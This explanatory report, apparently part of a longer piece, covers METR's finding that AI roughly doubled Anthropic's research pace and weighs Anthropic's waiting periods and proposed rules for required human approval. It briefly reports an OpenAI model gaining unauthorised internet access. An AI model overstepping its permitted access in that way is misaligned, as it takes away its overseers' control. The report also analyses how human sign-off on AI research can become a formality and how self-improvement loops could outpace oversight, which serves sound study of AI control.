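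Including unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that the data from released models alone could still be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

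METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If the normal pace was 30% higher than the one METR used, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9x to about 1.5x.

Evidence from Epoch AI makes this plausible. Epoch found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI progress. The best explanation was a separate, faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, almost a year into METR's comparison period. Reasoning models can't easily explain a further acceleration that began in October 2025, but their arrival partway through the comparison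 period could have made the average before that date too low.

The index also leaves out a lot of work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thinks the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, with less improvement on messy, harder-to-define tasks. A superhuman system has to do the messy work too, so Anthropic could be approaching one more slowly than the index suggests. But METR also says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so it could instead understate Anthropic's progress.

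### What caused the acceleration

METR's team had not expected much acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to produce it. Ryan Greenblatt, whose comparison of imaginary companies implied a large speed-up from full automation, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

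METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute was the obvious alternative to AI as a cause. But Anthropic's compute had been growing throughout, which would help explain steady progress, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

If total progress doubled while compute kept contributing at its old rate, the contribution from better methods must have more than doubled. If compute and better methods each used to provide half of the progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly assume, better methods would have to contribute three times as much as before.

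METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they can't rule out other causes, because METR had no comparison company that grew in the same way without using Claude.

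The 80% also applies only to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. When Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend in spring 2026, Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify. The 1.9 is therefore an average over a year in which people may have contributed a lot to the early gains and AI more to the later ones.

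### AI as an assistant

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research more by assisting people than by making fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interprets METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR's estimate is right, a company can double its pace while people still direct the research.

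Anthropic's automation index is consistent with this. The share of its model research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Suppose that 26% is a share of the original research time and Claude now does it instantly. Under Amdahl's law, that would make research only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast, so much of the gain would have to come from help with work that people still lead.

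Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was, but a laboratory is likely to hand over the easiest work first. Even when Claude leads, a person supervises.

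The amount of code produced is a less direct measure of the same change. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer.

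Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company doesn't reward engineers for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad their output than the engineers with a target for merged pull requests. But Demirer and colleagues found that more code can lead to few additional results even without a target.

Thomas Kwa nevertheless thinks the code figure is informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple calculation shows roughly why. If coding used to be a fraction a of a researcher's work, and σ between coding and the rest is 1, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^a. Researchers would be twice as productive if coding was a third of their work, and 2.8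 times as productive if it was half. If σ is below 1 and the amount of other work stays the same, the gain would be smaller, because the other work would limit total output.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would have grown only fourfold, and a researcher who used to spend a third of their time coding would be about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude checked his mathematics.

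Even if Kwa is right about researchers, the company's pace could rise by less. A researcher who finishes an analysis in half the time may still wait just as long for a training run.

### Twelve times as productive, or twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5.

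METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR's trials with developers also found that people are unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for having too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. Anthropic's summary of that survey had counted one missing response as a negative one.

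The two figures could still both be right. Suppose AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The company's pace then doubles if the unchanged part is about 45% of the original work, because 0.45 + 0.55/12 is about 0.5. This is only an illustration, since it takes the polls at face value. The table gives the unchanged share for other values.

| How many times faster AI makes the work it helps with | Unaffected share if the company is 1.3 times as fast | If it is 2 times as fast | If it is 3 times as fast |
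|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 72% | 40% | 20% |
| 12 | 75% | 45% | 27% |

If AI leaves 45% of the work unaffected, speeding up the rest by 12 times instead of 6 would raise the company's overall pace only from 1.8 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Staff could therefore be right that AI helps them twice as much as it did a few months ago, while the models improve only about 9% faster. If AI did its 55% of the work instantly, the overall pace would reach 2.2 times. To go beyond that, the company would have to speed up some of the other 45%.

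That 45% would include time spent waiting for chips and training runs, as well as meetings, approvals and decisions, so it is not an estimate of the human share. The calculation also assumes that all progress came from research. If half of the old progress came from growth in compute, the research itself would have to be three times as fast, and the unaffected share would fall to 27%.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what Anthropic's earlier report of a fourfold uplift would mean if taken literally. The company should be indifferent between having AI and having technical staff who could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. The author thinks it very unlikely that AI helped that much. A twelvefold uplift in this sense would need even stronger evidence, though newer models may well help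 more.

A trial can measure some of this without asking people how productive they feel. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

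Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, as developers had done in METR's second trial, spoiling its results. The pilot compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Running time is also easy to measure, so the task is much more like the problems agents already do well on than like choosing a research direction.

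The pilot is close to the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues wanted. Their threshold for a self-sustaining loop is a 15% gain per index point. A 1.8-fold gain would meet it only if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6 and the gain on this one task applied to research as a whole.

### Whether the pace is still rising

Ramez Naam doubts that the evidence shows a strong feedback loop. He thinks the level has risen, but the rate of progress has not kept climbing as one would expect from such a loop.

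One year of scores can't settle this. Suppose one company works at 1.9 times its old pace all year, while another steadily accelerates from the old pace to 2.8 times. Both make 1.9 years' worth of progress. If these trends continue, the first company makes another 1.9 years' worth the next year and the second makes 3.7.

METR judged that Anthropic's pace was about 2 in October 2026, barely above the average of 1.9 since October 2025. This fits Naam's view better than it fits a steady climb. But METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to include both companies in the example, and METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently. Even a constant pace would not rule out the feedback, because AI's growing help might only be making up for improvements that are getting harder to find.

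METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Human judgement is not among the four limits it lists. In the example with 45% of the work unaffected, the pace could never exceed 2.2 times its original level, even with plentiful computing and data. A pace well above that next year would mean that the unaffected share had shrunk or was never that large.

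### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR that it considered too sensitive.

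Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have produced agreement, since, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The index result is the easiest to assess, because METR published an interval and the results of other analyses. Readers have much less evidence for the 80% attributed to AI. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown how much people still limit the pace.

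McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would help other companies go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

Anthropic also had money at stake. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, and Anthropic controlled which evidence they could see. However, METR reached its own conclusions, and it is funded by donations rather than payments from the companies it assesses. Before the assessment, Anthropic had also publicly put the speed-up lower than METR did, which doesn't suggest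 it was trying to exaggerate.

### How Anthropic's own account changed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but thought the report's evidence didn't support that conclusion. It relied instead on other evidence that the model could not do such research. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. By October, METR thought something like this was happening.

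In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

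The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests more precision than Anthropic had. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI can speed up research before the company has to respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

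Anthropic's later figures were closer to METR's. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7. A true value of 1.7 would fit both figures and the August statement. When METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was speaking for herself, said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

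McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how the company measured up against its policy. In a November filing, Anthropic stated that its threshold was met, based on the models it expected to have.

Using expected models avoids a delay that comes with measuring progress from past scores. In the example, a company accelerates steadily over a year from its old pace to 2.8 times that pace. When it reaches 2.8, its average for the year is only 1.9 times the old pace. A company that waited for the yearly average to reach 2 would act when its actual pace was already well above 2.

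## Keeping people in the loop on purpose: Anthropic's waiting period and proposals for required human approval

So far, people have kept part of AI research because AI can't do it yet or because nobody has arranged for AI to do it. A company or legislature can also choose to slow the development loop when AI could continue without a break. On 30 November 2026, weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, chief executive Dario Amodei announced several limits of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a law that would impose stricter limits on every frontier company.

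### What has to wait

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work from the first day. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the waiting period may get longer.

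Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. This would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait, but it might apply to fewer models. Anthropic's rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", whereas the legal one would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than before (both quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

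Anthropic has also postponed pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

| Measure | What has to wait | What can continue |
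|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Capability research that uses the new model | Safety work with the new model, and capability research by people and older models |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a much more capable model to improve future frontier models | Capability research by people and older models |
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next generation | Research on what to include in that training |
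| Pause in general releases | Public access to new frontier models | Use inside the company |

The two waits may also add less delay than their length suggests. If a company would already spend ten days testing a new model before giving it to its researchers, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

### How much a fixed wait could slow the loop

Stopping all capability research for 14 days in each generation would have little effect while generations take half a year, but a large effect once they take a month. It would lengthen a 180-day generation by about 8%, to 194 days, and a 28-day generation by 50%, to 42 days.

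Suppose a generation took T days at the old pace, AI makes the research s times as fast, and everything then stops for w days. The generation now takes T/s + w days, so

speed-up = T / (T/s + w)

The table uses T = 180.

| Speed-up with no wait | With a 14-day stop | With a 60-day stop | With a 90-day stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 11 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
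| Unlimited | 13 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A complete stop of 90 days would keep progress below twice its old pace, however good AI became, but with a stop of 14 days, progress could still reach ten times the old pace.

A pause of any fixed length in every round would prevent the kind of runaway in which each round takes half as long as the last and any number of rounds fits into two years. If each pause lasted 14 days, 100 rounds would take almost six years.

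Companies could adapt, though. If they put twice as much progress into each generation, they would wait half as often. Under the proposed law, they might instead train a series of slightly better models, none of which counts as significantly more capable than the one before. To prevent that, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, not just with its immediate predecessor.

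### Research continues during the wait

Neither rule stops all capability research, so the real delay is shorter. During Anthropic's 14 days, the laboratory works at the pace it can manage with its previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as that, the wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/g) days

If a new model speeds up research by 10%, the 14-day wait delays progress by 1.3 days. In METR's pilot, participants with Claude Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast at one task as those with Opus 4.6. If that held for all research, the delay would be 6.2 days, lengthening a 180-day generation by 3.5% and a 28-day one by 22%. The delay approaches the full 14 days only when each model is many times as useful as the last, which is also when the loop is most likely to run away.

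The ceilings in the table no longer hold either, because people and older models could finish training another model before the wait is over, though without the newest model's help.

Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, supposes that six more model generations remain before the company can no longer stop its own AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. He considers both assumptions generous. If each new model made research 1.8 times as fast, the six waits would add only about 37 days.

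The exemption for safety work could shorten the delay further, because the rule depends on what the research is for. A training method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably counts as alignment work, but it also makes the agent a better researcher. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Claude is also helping Anthropic write replacements for software from outside suppliers. That is security work, but the researchers who build the next model may use some of the same software.

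Moving staff might slow capability research more than the wait does. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The pretraining delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks, because the remaining researchers can use the time to improve the training run.

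### Deciding and signing off

A waiting period gives people time to study a new model, but nobody has to approve anything when the period ends. A rule could require that approval. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training, internal use or release. Mathur reports that Anthropic already assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training.

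How much such a rule achieves depends on what the person does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a manager exercises oversight if they study the results of an experiment, have time to ask for another one and can refuse to go on, but not if they approve whatever the agent recommends. The company's records may look the same in both cases.

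Suppose ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week and together must approve 300 proposed experiments a week. They can spend an hour on each. If agents increase the number of proposals to 3,000, the reviewers have six minutes for each. If they still spend an hour on each, the backlog grows by 2,700 proposals a week, and after ten weeks it would take 90 weeks to clear. Required approval would either set the pace of the research or become a formality. At the software company with the output target, where code changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, people mostly let changes through without comment.

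Better tools could help reviewers keep up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, that companies can monitor agents continuously in a way people would not accept for themselves, and that automating routine work can free researchers for oversight. But companies may use that time to work on capabilities instead, and researchers who no longer work with the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Reviewers who rely on an AI system's summary also have to trust that it includes anything that would change their decision.

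A company could instead require human approval only for a few important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. People could then make those decisions properly, but progress could still speed up enough to leave very little time between them. If one approval took a week in each generation and AI did everything else instantly, a generation that used to take 180 days would take seven, making progress about 26 times as fast.

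### How a minimum could be measured

Chan, Padarath and colleagues ask whether governments should require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, but don't answer the question. Such a requirement would need a way to measure human involvement. They suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, which actions agents have permission to take, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to computing rather than people. Companies could also recheck past work to see how many errors reviewers missed.

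None of these would make a good legal minimum by itself. A company could meet a staffing requirement by employing people whose work never delays the research. A requirement that human work take up a minimum share of current research time would be even easier to meet. If people kept just 1% of the original work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 100 times as fast, yet human work would take up all of the research time. To keep progress slow, the minimum would have to be based on how long the work took before AI, which hardly anyone recorded.

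Regulators can learn more by looking at the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, oversight is probably failing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, since companies may not want competitors to see them. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research has also called for reports on how much of the loop companies have automated.

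### The cost of waiting alone

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led a competitor by 90 days and each new model made research 1.8 times as fast, a 90-day wait would set it back 40 days per generation, and its lead would be gone after the third. With the 14-day wait, the lead would last until the 15th generation. This may be why Anthropic has adopted the short wait on its own and wants a law before anyone has to accept the long one.

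Its competitors have not all slowed down. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI paused training of most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards, so that developers who take longer over safety don't lose out, as reported in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

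Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, six weeks of computing costs about $4.3 billion. Anthropic can still use the chips to serve customers or do other research, but it needs revenue from competitive models to keep paying for them.

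In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it didn't achieve this, and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, any slowdown would have to be industry-wide. The November measures go somewhat further, because Anthropic adopted them without waiting for its competitors.

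Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors approve of slower research. Some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Shareholders also have limited power to object, because the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can elect most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

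That protects the founders from shareholders but not from competition. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and argues that organisations end up handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed. If that is right, a company that voluntarily keeps people in the loop will face more pressure to remove them as AI improves, because each human step will hold up more work.

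### Whether outsiders could check

To verify the 14-day wait, an outsider would need to know when training ended, which model each research job used, and what the job was for. Usage records could show which model was used, but the purpose of a job is partly a matter of judgement. The pretraining delay is harder to verify, because only Anthropic knows what it had planned for November. A company that was behind schedule for technical reasons could describe the lost weeks as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a reader of the essay can't rule it out.

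Amodei's own proposals partly address the problem. He wants independent audits, and evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both but doubts they are strong enough yet. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and that Anthropic has already shown it will prepare one document for regulators and another for its own use. He says current evaluators at AI companies don't have the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

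### Too little, or too much

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop. He objects to making the longer wait depend on a law, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any available delay without waiting for others. Some politicians also think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

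Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI's benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. The concern about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, so it leaves open whether Amodei would want one that everyone joined.

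Others reject the slowdown itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also expects regulation to protect the existing leaders if only companies with many lawyers can follow the rules. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt small developers but cover a newcomer that catches up. Parekh adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed Amodei's first call, in September, for a slower pace, and that Washington dismissed it as a hoax.

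The best argument for the 14-day rule is that it makes a longer wait practical. To enforce it, Anthropic has to define which models count, separate capability research from safety work, and control which model its researchers use for each. Once it can do that, extending the wait to 90 days is mostly a matter of accepting the drawbacks of a longer delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from accelerating out of control. He says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

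Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but not for every study. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace took 11 weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.
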